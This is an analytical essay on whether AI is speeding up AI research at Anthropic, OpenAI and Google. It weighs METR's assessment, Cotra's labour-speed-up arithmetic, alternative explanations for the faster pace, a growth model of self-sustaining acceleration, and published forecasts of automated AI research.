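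METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The rule depends on whether the true value is above 2, and a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to settle that.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

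Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If AI speeds up only the search for algorithms, that search has to go three times as fast to double overall progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

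That search takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra suggests that labour may now have to speed up around 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a labour speed-up of about 12 times.

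Under the earlier bottleneck formula, doubling the total required u to be about 0.49, so people would still be doing nearly half of the work at the old speed. But if experiments are as important as Cotra assumes, cutting u to 0.1 speeds up labour by 8.5 times, algorithms by √8.5, or 2.9 times, and the models' overall progress by just under 2 times. A measured doubling could therefore mean that AI has taken over about half of the researchers' work or nine tenths of it.

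Small changes in the starting figure also change the result a lot. If AI has made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers, the search for algorithms must be 1.8 times as fast and labour 3.2 times as fast. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold labour speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely.

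### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may have adopted a powerful training method later than its competitors. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Neither company's trend visibly steepened again afterwards.

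This would explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view of the current pace, but that view rests largely on the redacted evidence. The public curve can't settle the question, because either a better training method or useful coding agents could have made it steeper starting at about the same time.

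dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data quite well. Mythos was a larger type of model, so some of the jump may have come from its size. That would still leave a substantial acceleration to explain.

Combining companies' figures can also make growth appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, even if neither company was speeding up. A chart of the best AI models can show the same effect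 when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

### No significant speed-up at Google

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

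The 88% doesn't give u, because u depends on how much time people still spend on the work. If people did all of the work on those changes at the old speed and none on the rest, coding would go only 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as fast. If steering an agent took a fifth as long as writing the code, people would spend 17.6% of the original time, and coding could go 5.7 times as fast. To estimate u, Google would have to measure the hours people still put in, including time spent waiting for agents and checking their work.

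In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense, was a major factor in the company's recent progress. His remark and the safety report can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. METR's figure of 1.9 likewise compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a version of the company that has the same chips and staff but no AI assistance.

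### Benchmarks and real research tasks

OpenAI's data show agents doing a great deal of work with a lot of human help. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown significantly. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

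According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), by November agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares figures like these with benchmark trends. An extrapolation for September 1 implied that the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI measured on its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google measured (about 9 minutes).

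These comparisons may be too harsh. Researchers may delegate some tasks that are impossible as stated, which benchmark designers try to remove. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the other two companies, and it has published much less data of this kind. Still, the gap is so large that benchmark time horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

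Even a 46% success rate is very useful on tasks where a program can easily check the results, since three independent tries would produce at least one success 84% of the time. On other tasks, a researcher has to check every try.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that better scores on checkable tasks will lead to AI systems that improve themselves. He argues that companies train models on the same kind of problem that benchmarks use, so scores improve but the other skills that research needs do not. He cites an experiment in which agents tackled questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the necessary software, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

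That is good evidence that current agents can't yet run a research project alone. It is weaker evidence that they don't speed up research, because a researcher can stop a failed approach and redirect them. Much of the work of improving a model, such as making training code faster or finding bugs, can also be checked automatically. Salvaggio's argument is strongest against forecasts that extrapolate directly from benchmark trends to research without people.

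### When acceleration would sustain itself

Faster progress need not keep getting faster. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote one of METR's *Notes* about an economic model of whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A standard growth model shows what this takes. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort, including work by AI:

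growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β.

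With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before. But suppose research also needs experiments, which matter as much as labour, and the number of experiments is fixed. Doubling efficiency, A, then multiplies R by only √2, which halves the effective value of λ to 0.4. Each doubling now takes 7% longer than the one before. Better software can also make experiments cheaper, so the real effect would probably lie between these two cases.

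Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show that it has met this condition, because the company is still adding chips and people. Growing resources can speed up progress for years, and progress can then slow down when they stop growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

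If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries outside the AI companies should also come faster. In an August 2026 study for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records are useful because nobody designed them as tests for AI. But these fields have unusually good checkers, so discoveries could speed up dramatically there and only modestly in research that depends on slow experiments.

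Counting discoveries also has problems. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, the count for that month jumped, but the results came from a list of problems people had built up over decades. The rate could fall once models have solved the ones they can. AI companies also keep many of their best training methods secret, so the discoveries most relevant to self-improvement may never become public.

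### Forecasts and how earlier ones did

The published forecasts describe different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build a better version of itself completely autonomously when asked. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, so it could meet its target without Clark's prediction coming true.

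OpenAI says it met its previous goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows a lot of human help, since people intervened frequently even on much shorter tasks.

Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, before METR's assessment, Kwa used a model with only eight parameters to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The forecasts differ partly because their methods weight the latest acceleration differently.

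Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

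The missed forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue are a good reason to distrust confident claims that progress is about to stall. They are weaker support for any particular date for full automation, because the end of human involvement in research is much harder to forecast and score than either. Errors on related questions also tend to go in the same direction, so many missed forecasts may amount to only a few independent mistakes.

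### What would change a forecast

Anthropic's scores over the next year could help show which explanation is right. dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year on the company's index. If METR's ratio of 1.9 is right, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. A return to 15 would suggest that the acceleration had a temporary cause. Steady progress at 29 would fit a one-time improvement in training, as nostalgebraist suggests, or AI assistance that is only just keeping up with harder problems. A further rise to 40 or 50 without faster growth in chips or staff would be strong evidence that the gains are compounding.

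Gains in benchmark scores need to be matched by improvement on real work. A forecaster should expect faster automation if agents at OpenAI and Google begin finishing day-long research tasks with little human intervention, especially tasks without an automatic checker. If benchmark scores keep rising while people step in as often as before, u is not falling much, and the forecaster should expect automation later. If research at OpenAI and Google accelerates as it did at Anthropic once they have equally good agents, AI assistance becomes a more likely cause of the acceleration.

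A company could test directly whether better AI speeds up research by giving its newest agents to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and last year's agents to the rest, with the same chips and staffing for both groups. After six months, it could compare how much each team's work improved a model on tasks that neither group had seen. Delaying useful tools for half of the teams would set back their work, but the experiment would measure the contribution of better AI without relying on a trend line from before October 2025.
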